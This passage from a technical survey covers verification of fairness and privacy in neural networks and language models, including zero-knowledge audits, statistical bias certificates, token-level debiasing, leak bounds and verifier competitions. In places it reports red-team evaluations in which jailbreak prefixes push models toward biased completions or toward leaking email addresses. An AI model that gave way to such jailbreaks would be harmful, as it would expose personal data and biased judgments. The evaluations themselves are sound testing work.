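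The guarantee assumes that the bank, the auditor and the applicants do not collude, that nobody adds fake applicants, and that applicants give true information. A bank that could add fake applicants could make its approval rates look equal without changing how it treats real ones. The auditor learns how many applicants each group had.

The four systems compare as follows:

| System | What the bank proves | Largest model | Proving time | What the customer must trust |
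|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Same decision for everyone near one customer | Hidden layers of 8 and 2 units | 1.2–4.9 minutes per customer | That everyone has the same commitment, and that the missing check does not matter |
| PANDA | Same decision for every input near a given one | 2.9 million parameters | 4–6 minutes per input | That rounding does not change the result |
| FairZK | A fairness score | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | The group statistics, and that the score tracks fairness |
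| OATH | Gap in approval rates among past customers | 42.5 million parameters (estimated) | 83 minutes per audit for logistic regression, 112 days for the largest model | No collusion, no fake customers, true applications |

### Proving that training was private

A certificate of differential privacy has to cover the training run, not just the finished weights. Zhang and colleagues cite Confidential-DPproof (Shamsabadi et al., 2024) as extending zero-knowledge proofs to differentially private training. A bank could use such a proof to show that it clipped the gradients and added the required noise, as in DP-SGD, without revealing the training data or the network.

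If the bank chose its own "random" numbers for the noise, it could pick values close to zero, and the arithmetic that followed would still be correct. OATH solves a similar problem for networks that make random decisions. It has the bank and the other party generate the random numbers together, so that neither controls the result.

The customer would still have to trust the contents of the dataset. As with VaultGemma, a guarantee for each record protects Maria less if the dataset contains several copies of her record. Since the dataset is secret, she could not rule out copies unless the bank also proved that the dataset contains no duplicates.

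### Correct proofs and fair decisions

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the bank did a calculation correctly on the committed inputs, but not that the result describes the bank's real customers. For example, the loan network approves equal shares of the two groups in one of the earlier populations but not in another. A proof of equal rates in the first population would be correct, but it would not show equal rates in the second.

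*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that even when an audit dataset comes from the right population, a certificate based on it may not carry over to fresh data from that population if the model's owner knew the dataset beforehand. The paper recommends audit data that is independent of both the model and its training data, and proves that a protocol built on this principle gives certificates that hold for the population, up to a small error.

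The data is independent of the network because the bank commits to its finished network before the auditor draws a new random sample of applicants. Luck and colleagues argue that auditors should keep collecting fresh data, because a sample stops being independent once a model's owner has learned much of it. The auditor therefore needs a new sample if the bank fails the audit and returns with a revised network.

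Sampling error then limits how precisely the certificate can bound the true gap. With 10,000 fresh applicants from each group, Hoeffding's inequality puts both measured approval rates within 1.5 percentage points of the true ones with 95% confidence. If the measured gap is 5 points, the true gap is at most about 8, with the same confidence. Demographic parity needs only the applicants' features and groups, so an auditor could collect such a sample fairly quickly. Equal opportunity also requires knowing which applicants would repay. That can take years to find out, and nobody observes it for applicants who never got a loan.

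## Statistical certificates for language models

PANDA certified individual decisions of networks with up to 2.9 million parameters. Large language models have billions, which makes them harder to certify. Their output is also free text, so no inequality on a score separates a fair answer from a biased one. There are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens, and no numerical range like "incomes from 0.6 to 0.7" defines a meaningful set of them.

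Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, argue that exact verifiers need the weights and give bounds too loose to be conclusive for large models. An exact verifier's answer would also be predictable, because attackers can nearly always find a prompt that produces a biased response. In an early version, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), the team called checking every input "futile" and proposed instead measuring how often a model is biased.

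### From samples to a certificate

Suppose the bank uses a language model to write a short assessment of each loan applicant. A statistical certificate takes four steps:

1. Define a probability distribution over pairs of prompts that differ only in the protected attribute. For example, pick an applicant's file at random and write one version for each group.
2. Give the model both prompts, in separate conversations.
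3. Have a judge, which can be a classifier or another language model, decide whether the two answers differ in a biased way.
4. Repeat with n independent pairs, and compute a confidence interval for the true rate of biased pairs.

Suppose the judge finds no bias in 100 pairs. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The bank can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3%. When the judge finds no bias in n pairs, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs.

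Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends this calculation to any number of violations. It gives a lower and an upper limit and splits the 5% between them, so its upper limit here would be 3.6%. Like VeriFair, the method treats the model as a black box.

### The first bias certificates

The main test used 250 unfinished sentences about professions, which each model had to complete once for a man and once for a woman. For each sentence, the team drew 50 random prefixes, put each before both prompts, and computed a 95% interval for the share of unbiased pairs of completions. Some prefixes were random tokens, while others started from a jailbreak (text written to get around a model's safety training) and mixed in instructions from other jailbreaks. The table gives the intervals, averaged over the 250 sentences.

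| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Certified, random tokens | Certified, mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |

With 50 pairs and no violations, the lower limit is 92.9%, so 93–100% is the best result any model could get. The test cannot reliably distinguish a model that is biased 1% of the time from one that is biased 4% of the time. Some good results also come from refusals, because Chaudhary and colleagues count a refusal to answer as unbiased, and Claude and the Llama 2 models often refused. All nine models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

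The certificates depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. Mistral 7B appears almost unbiased with random tokens but is biased more than half the time with mixed jailbreaks, although the sentences are the same. Neither distribution resembles what the bank's staff would type, so the bank would need its own, just as it needs a population model to verify group fairness. Even then, a limit of 3% would apply to the average over that distribution, and would not stop an attacker who finds one prompt that produces biased text from using it every time.

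### How good is the judge?

The certificate bounds the rate at which the judge reports bias, which can differ from the actual rate of bias. In a study of the profession test, the judge's verdicts matched those of human raters in 76% of cases.

Suppose a judge catches a share t of the biased pairs and wrongly flags a share f of the others. The flagged rate is then tp + f(1 − p), so

p = (flagged rate − f) / (t − f).

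If the judge never flags a fair pair but misses half of the biased ones, a 3% limit on the rate of flagged pairs implies a 6% limit on the rate of biased pairs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds pass/fail certificates using the judge's true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f, and finds that a tester who knew both rates exactly could prove much more than other approaches achieve. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also corrects for the judge's errors and reports the remaining uncertainty.

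A tester can also rely less on a single judge. *QuantiBias* (2026), a test of whether compressing a model makes it more biased, uses two judges from different companies and checks them against human labels. A compressed model fails if it endorses stereotypes at least 3 percentage points more often than the original and the 95% interval for the increase excludes zero. It can also fail if it rebuts them less often.

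### Lumos

An auditor needs to see exactly which distribution and judge were used, because the result depends heavily on both. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small programming language for specifying them. The first line of a program sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the statistical method. The next lines draw a random prompt by picking connected pieces of text from a graph, and the last line passes the model's answers to a judge. In the program for counterfactual bias, the two prompts ask the model to complete a sentence for "a male engineer" and "a female engineer" after the same random prefix. An auditor who objects to the prefixes can change the lines that generate them and rerun the program.

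The confidence interval is valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos therefore requires that the judge and other tools keep no memory between samples and don't change during the test. The same condition applies to the model, so a certificate for a model behind a web service is no longer valid when the company updates the model.

Lumos can also express safety rules. Across 200 simulated driving scenes per condition, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL 7B correctly answered that a right turn was possible in 78–88% of cases in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. Writing the programs takes little expertise, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced correct ones from plain descriptions of every property in the paper, though the team had to refine some of the descriptions. However, Lumos accepts any judge the user supplies and does not check whether that judge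 recognises bias.

### Would any rewording have changed the answer?

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Compared to What?*. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Most of the changes after the gender swap may therefore reflect sensitivity to any change in wording rather than gender bias.

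One proposal is to compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the tokens, because edits that change more tokens also change more answers. On one medical question, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

Yang and colleagues then repeated an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they used the paraphrase as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests on two Llama 3.1 models were significant, and none of those involved gender. In a benchmark of high-stakes decisions about people, none of 14 demographic comparisons was significant, although some of the raw effects were large.

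These results do not show that the models are unbiased. The repeated medical study had only 100 patient descriptions. Even with 919 questions, the difference between 14.9% and 14.1% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, so a modest gender effect could go undetected. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real bias harder to detect.

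The method finds bias when there is enough data. On 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds that Qwen3 32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5. Few answers changed, because the log-odds were usually much further than 0.5 from zero.

For certificates, the objection matters more when the result is bad. Suppose the judge flags 15 of the bank's 100 pairs, which gives an interval of about 9–24%. If it also flags 14 of 100 pairs that differ only by a harmless rewording, the interval is still correct, but the bank cannot attribute the differences to the protected attribute. A good result remains informative because if at most 3% of pairs differ for any reason, the attribute can be responsible for at most 3%.

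Neither baseline in the original bias certificates replaces the gender swap with a rewording. Without prefixes, the judge flagged fewer than 1% of pairs for most models, so rewording can't have had much effect there. With jailbreaks, nobody knows how many of the flagged pairs the judge would still have flagged if the prompts had differed in wording instead of gender.

Baselines help identify what caused a difference, but an applicant may care more about the decision. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a pair of applicants who differ only in the attribute but get different decisions is still a counterexample to dependency fairness.

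### COFT: a statistical guarantee for each token

The methods above measure a model without changing it. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, change how the model picks each token:

1. Replace the sensitive words in the prompt with neutral masks, and run the model on both the original and the masked prompt.
2. Blend the two sets of probabilities. Each token's new probability is proportional to (original)^(1−λ) × (masked)^λ.
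3. Keep only tokens whose probability is above a threshold in both the blend and the masked version, and pick one of them at random according to the blend. If no token passes, use the most likely token in the blend.

Suppose the model is about to describe an applicant as a "poor" or "good" risk. The probabilities of these two words are 60% and 40% with the original prompt, and 30% and 70% with the masked one. With λ = 0.6, the blend gives "poor" 41% and "good" 59%.

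COFT sets the threshold using conformal prediction. It runs on calibration texts and picks a threshold that the correct next token passes in at least 90% of cases (α = 0.10). If new texts are statistically interchangeable with the calibration texts, the correct token will also pass at least 90% of the time on average.

This guarantee limits how often the filter rejects a correct token, but not how often it admits a biased one, so a filter that admitted every token would satisfy it. If the threshold in the example is 5%, both words pass, even though the attribute raises the chance of "poor" from 30% to 41%. The guarantee also applies to only one token at a time. Over T tokens, the simple combined bound is 1 − Tα, which reaches zero after ten tokens, while the experiments allowed up to 256.

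The evidence that COFT reduces bias is therefore experimental. On Llama 2 13B, the rate of biased answers on the question-answering benchmark BBQ dropped from 27% to 14%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell from 47.9% to 47.5% and text generation slowed by 10%. Fayyazi and colleagues report similar results on the other models they tested, including Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. Across six bias tests on Llama 2 13B, the average bias score was 0.149 with blending alone and 0.129 with the filter added.

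Setting λ = 1 would give a much stronger guarantee. The model would then use only the masked prompt, so the masked words could affect the answer only through their length, since COFT inserts one mask per token. This corresponds to deleting the attribute from the loan network, and proxies such as a name or a school can still reveal it unless COFT masks them too.

### Certificates for leaked personal information

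For privacy, exact methods are still possible in a limited form. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a verifier can add up the probabilities of whole responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this with branch and bound. It repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished response by one token and checks each finished response for a violation. If finished responses without private data have a total probability of 70%, those with private data have 20%, and the remaining 10% is unfinished, then the probability of a leak is certainly between 20% and 30%.

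The privacy test used Enron email addresses, which became public after the energy company collapsed. Each prompt began with a random jailbreak, gave five people's names and addresses, and ended with another person's name. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if the model would output any of 3,294 listed addresses with a probability above 10%. They checked 300 random prompts on each of five models, including Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution are risky for each model.

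The bounds for each prompt are certain, and only the generalization from 300 prompts to the whole distribution is statistical. But BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, and the number of possible responses grows quickly with their length. The privacy test stopped at 16 tokens.

Lumos can also call BEAVER. In ten tests with 50 prompts each, Chaudhary and colleagues certified average leak probabilities of 24–48% for Qwen3 4B and 10–61% for Llama 3.2 3B. When they sampled one response per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval was only 1–6% for both. BEAVER analyses the raw probabilities, while default settings often cut off unlikely tokens. The higher figures are relevant to an attacker who has downloaded the model and can choose its settings, and the lower ones to someone using a service with fixed settings.

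Neither certificate establishes that an address came from the training data. A model could guess it from the pattern in the five examples, and the test would count this as a leak. Showing that one person's record caused the output would require a leave-one-out comparison like those in Sphynx and LUCID. Differential privacy would limit the record's effect on the output for every possible prompt, but only if the developer had trained the model with it, as Google did with VaultGemma.

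## How fairness and privacy verification compare with safety verification

Most certificates for language models rely on sampling. On smaller networks, exact verifiers can prove safety, fairness and some privacy properties, although the proofs differ in scope and assumptions.

| | Safety | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the property ranges over | Every input in a region | Every pair of people who differ in the protected attribute, or the decision rates in a population | Every training set that lacks or changes one record, and for LUCID every input as well |
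| Copies of the network | One, or two for global robustness | Two for pairs, one for group rates | One per record plus the original, often merged into a hyper-network; none for a proof about DP-SGD |
| What the user must assume | The rule and the region are the right ones | The attribute, the similarity rule and the limits on valid people are right; group rates also need a population model | Retraining is reproducible (LUCID), or the code follows the algorithm (DP-SGD) |
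| Largest networks | 138 million parameters, near single images | FairQuant: 10,000 hidden units, all inputs. NNV3: 50 hidden units, near single people. FairZK: 47 million parameters, for a score only | LUCID: 200 hidden units. VaultGemma: a billion parameters, by a proof about training |
| What a counterexample shows | One input on which the network breaks the rule | Two people whom the network treats differently, or a gap in rates | An input whose label depends on one person's record, or an attack that succeeds too often |

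Counterexamples also differ in who can check them. Anyone with the network can confirm a safety violation by running it once, or an unfair pair by running it twice. Confirming that Maria's record changed a label requires retraining the network without her record, which usually only the bank can do.

### Why the network sizes differ so much

The network sizes in the table cannot be used to rank the tools, because the proofs cover different ranges of inputs. The network with 138 million parameters classifies photographs, and each proof about it covers small changes to one photograph, while FairQuant's result covers every person that the network it analyzes could assess.

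FairQuant can attempt to cover the whole input space because tables of personal data have few columns. Halving every feature's range once produces 64 boxes for COMPAS and about a million for German Credit. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and halving each pixel's range would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore check only inputs close to one image, while ACAS Xu has just five inputs, so verifiers can check whole regions.

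The smallest and largest networks in the table both come from privacy verification. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen acknowledge that LUCID's networks may look small beside those in robustness research. They explain that LUCID's property covers every possible input and one more network than there are training records, which means 32,562 networks for the Adult data. Even at two seconds per network, a verifier would take 18 hours for one query, and the bank would have to train all the networks first.

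Abstract Gradient Training avoids the copies, but its intervals widen at every training step. The proof for DP-SGD needs neither copies nor intervals, and its limit on each record's contribution does not depend on the number of weights. However, the proof does not show which decisions the trained network makes.

### Shared benchmarks

Safety researchers can compare their tools because they test them on the same problems. VNN-COMP, the annual verifier competition, grew out of a 2019 workshop, and its organisers count more than 100 benchmarks so far on their website. Each benchmark is a set of networks and rules, with a time limit for every problem. The organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost and scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points.

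In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted to include, and nine extended ones. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, came first, followed by NeuralSAT and then PyRAT.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track and scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. A new tool, Vibecheck, came second with 2,279 points. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

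Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove a single rule for 41 of the networks. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems for the network with 138 million parameters, but it settled only 38 of 60 on a new benchmark made from image classifiers trained to be robust.

The competition also reveals the tools' mistakes. When two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. In the 2026 regular track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer.

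This check cannot catch every false proof. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers and received the full score, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed problems for which an attack found a counterexample, so the other tools would have had trouble showing it if some of ACT's proofs were wrong.

Neither year's list includes a fairness or privacy task. The benchmarks cover subjects such as image recognition, aircraft, power grids, malware and database systems. Fairness researchers use the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan collected for Fairify as an informal benchmark, but they have no common rules for doing so. Different tools gave opposite answers for the bank marketing networks BM4 and BM7, and nobody has established whether they were checking the same property. A shared specification file and the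 competition's rule on counterexamples would probably have resolved the disagreement quickly.

Fairness tools also differ in the properties they check. Tumlin and colleagues say they cannot yet compare NNV3 directly with FairSquare or Justicia, because those tools check group fairness while NNV3 checks individual fairness. They plan to add group fairness to NNV3.

Privacy verification is even newer. When Reshef and colleagues introduced Sphynx in 2023, they wrote that no existing verifier could analyze the privacy of people in the training set.

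### VNN-LIB 2.0

The file format may be one reason VNN-COMP has no fairness tasks. The competition describes its problems in the VNN-LIB language, and version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output. Anyone who wanted to compare two runs of a network first had to merge two copies of it into a single network, as CertiFair does.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of merging. The verifier cannot reuse results from one copy when it analyses the other, and the merged file is not the one that people will run.

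Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, allows a query to name several networks. The main part of a dependency fairness query for the loan network could look like this:

```
(declare-network first
  (declare-input P real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(declare-network second
  (equal-to first)
  (declare-input Q real [2])
  (declare-output T real [1]))

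(assert (and (>= P[0] 0.0) (<= P[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== Q[0] P[0]))
(assert (== P[1] 0.0))
(assert (== Q[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (and (< S[0] 0.0) (>= T[0] 0.0))
            (and (>= S[0] 0.0) (< T[0] 0.0))))
```

P and Q are two applicants, each with an income in position 0 and a protected attribute in position 1, and S and T are their scores. The assertions require the applicants to have the same income, different attributes and opposite decisions. A verifier searches for values that satisfy all the assertions. It could return the unfair pair from earlier, in which both applicants have an income of 0.5. If no such values existed, the network would be fair.

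The line "equal-to first" means that both names refer to the same file, so the verifier can share bounds between the copies. The type "real" means that the verifier may ignore rounding errors, whereas version 1.0 left unclear whether it could.

Another keyword, "isomorphic-to", links networks that have the same structure but different weights. Roy and colleagues designed it to compare a network with a retrained or compressed version. Leave-one-out privacy also compares two such networks, the original and one trained without Maria's record.

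Four extended benchmarks in 2026 were available only in the new format. Ladner and colleagues do not describe them, but the names of two, "monotonic" and "isomorphic" ACAS Xu, match uses Roy and colleagues give for the two keywords. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonic problems. On the isomorphic problems, α,β-CROWN found 46 proofs and four counterexamples, and PyRAT found 40 proofs. The time limits averaged about 100 seconds. These networks have 300 ReLUs each, more than most of the fairness networks in earlier sections. General-purpose verifiers may therefore already be able to handle many questions about pairs of people.

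The new format cannot express group fairness or differential privacy. A query checks whether certain values exist, so it cannot describe an approval rate or the probability that training returns a particular network. The format can express leave-one-out privacy in principle, but the bank would have to declare 10,001 networks.

### Robust training can expose training records

A bank may want a network that is robust, fair and private. These aims are compatible, since a network that refuses every applicant is robust, treats all groups alike and reveals nothing about its training data. Conflicts arise when the network must also be accurate.

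*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song et al., 2019) examines six training methods that defend against small changes to an input, three of which produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. All six made membership inference easier than ordinary training did, increasing the attacker's advantage over guessing by a factor of up to 4.5.

To see why, suppose that in the loan example Maria repaid her loan and had an income of 0.66 and a = 0. With or without her record, ordinary training sets the approval threshold for her group at 0.65, as in the original loan network. If her record is included, robust training with δ = 0.04 pushes the network to approve everyone with an income from 0.62 to 0.70, which lowers the threshold to 0.62. An applicant in her group with an income of 0.63 then gets a loan only if Maria's record was in the data. Robust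 training spreads each record's influence over a neighbourhood, and Song and colleagues found that the leakage depends partly on that neighbourhood's size.

Averages can hide the risk to people like Maria, whose records lie close to the boundary. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues that earlier work may have severely underestimated the risk, partly because it reported only averages over many records. The paper instead estimates the risk for each record. Jebreel and colleagues' objection to membership inference as a measure of privacy is about how often attacks succeed in practice, so it does not contradict the claim that robust training increases leakage.

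The bank can avoid the problem by using DP-SGD to train for robustness. All the altered inputs in Maria's neighbourhood come from her record, so their effect can go into a single gradient, which DP-SGD clips as usual, and the privacy proof still holds. But training for both robustness and privacy reduces accuracy. In the VNN-COMP benchmark of robustly trained classifiers, the networks trained for the larger of two perturbation sizes recognised only about 57% of photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. Those networks were trained without any noise for privacy.

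Some certificates cover several properties at once. For example, the 10,001 loan networks with biases from −1.02 to −0.98 all approve any applicant whose income is within 0.05 of 0.72, whatever the value of the attribute. The lowest possible score for these applicants occurs at a = 0 and is 2 × 0.67 − 1.02 − 0.3 = 0.02, which is positive. This calculation proves that the decision for an applicant with an income of 0.72 is robust, does not depend on the attribute, and reveals nothing about any single training record. Sphynx could check a set of networks like this, but the result would cover only the neighbourhood of one applicant.

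### Private training can widen the gap between groups

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for groups with few training records. In one experiment, a gender classifier trained with DP-SGD was much less accurate on Black faces than on white ones. DP-SGD tended to widen the accuracy gap for groups on which the ordinary network was already less accurate.

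Clipping and noise both contribute to the disparity between groups. Suppose a batch has 950 records from group 0, with gradients of length 0.5, and 50 from group 1, with gradients of length 3 because the network fits them badly. Before clipping, group 1 supplies 150 of the total length of 625, or 24%. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of C = 1 reduces this to 50 of 525, or less than 10%. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 is then 8% of group 1's contribution but less than 1% of group 0's.

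This does not have to happen when there is enough training data. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy Has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved that the group fairness of a private model approaches that of the ordinary model as the number of training records grows. Their bound relies on a strongly convex error function, which neural networks generally lack. It also guarantees only that the private model will be about as fair as the ordinary one, which may itself be unfair.

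Other researchers suggested that the gap arose because experimenters had reused settings chosen for ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. Choosing settings specifically for the private networks often gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the gap. They also found that a gap on one measure of performance does not always appear on another. A bank therefore has to test its private network on the measure it cares about, rather than rely on a fairness test of the ordinary version.

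### Exact equal opportunity

Cummings, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On the Compatibility of Privacy and Fairness*, proved a stricter limit. No training method can satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0, always achieve exact equal opportunity, and be more accurate than a constant network. The idea behind the result is short:

1. With δ = 0, changing one record cannot reduce the probability of a network to zero. If training could return a network for one dataset, it could therefore return the same network for any other dataset of that size.
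2. Take any network that approves some people and refuses others. There is a population in which it approves every good borrower in one group and refuses every good borrower in the other. For the loan network, this happens if all good borrowers have an income of 0.6.
3. The network is unfair for that population, but training could still return it there. A method that is always exactly fair can therefore return only constant networks.

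The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem to. Step 1 fails when δ is above zero, as it is in DP-SGD. Exact equality is also very hard to meet, even without a privacy requirement. If a test sample has 7 good borrowers in one group and 11 in the other, their approval rates can be equal only at 0% or 100%.

Cummings and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when a small gap in rates is acceptable. With enough data, their efficient private algorithm learns, with high probability, an accurate classifier whose rates are nearly equal. The group fairness verifiers in earlier sections already allow a gap, such as a ratio of 0.8 or a difference of 10 percentage points, so the theorem does not rule out their certificates.

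It also does not apply to dependency fairness, which does not depend on the population. If a bank removes the protected attribute and trains with DP-SGD, every network that training could return will satisfy both properties exactly, although the proxy objection still applies.

### Verifying a private network

Differential privacy covers anything later computed from the trained network without going back to the training data. If the bank trains with DP-SGD first, it can then run safety and fairness verifiers on the finished network and publish the proofs and counterexamples without increasing ε.

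Acting on a verifier's results can increase the privacy loss. Suppose a bank trains a network with ε = 1 and a verifier finds it unfair, so the bank trains nine more, each with ε = 1, and releases the fairest of the ten. Adding the ten values gives a guarantee of ε = 10 for the whole process. Fitting a population model to the training records also uses private data, and so does a repair with ProF, which adjusts the network to 100 people from the training set. The repaired network would keep the original privacy guarantee only if those 100 people came from outside the training set.
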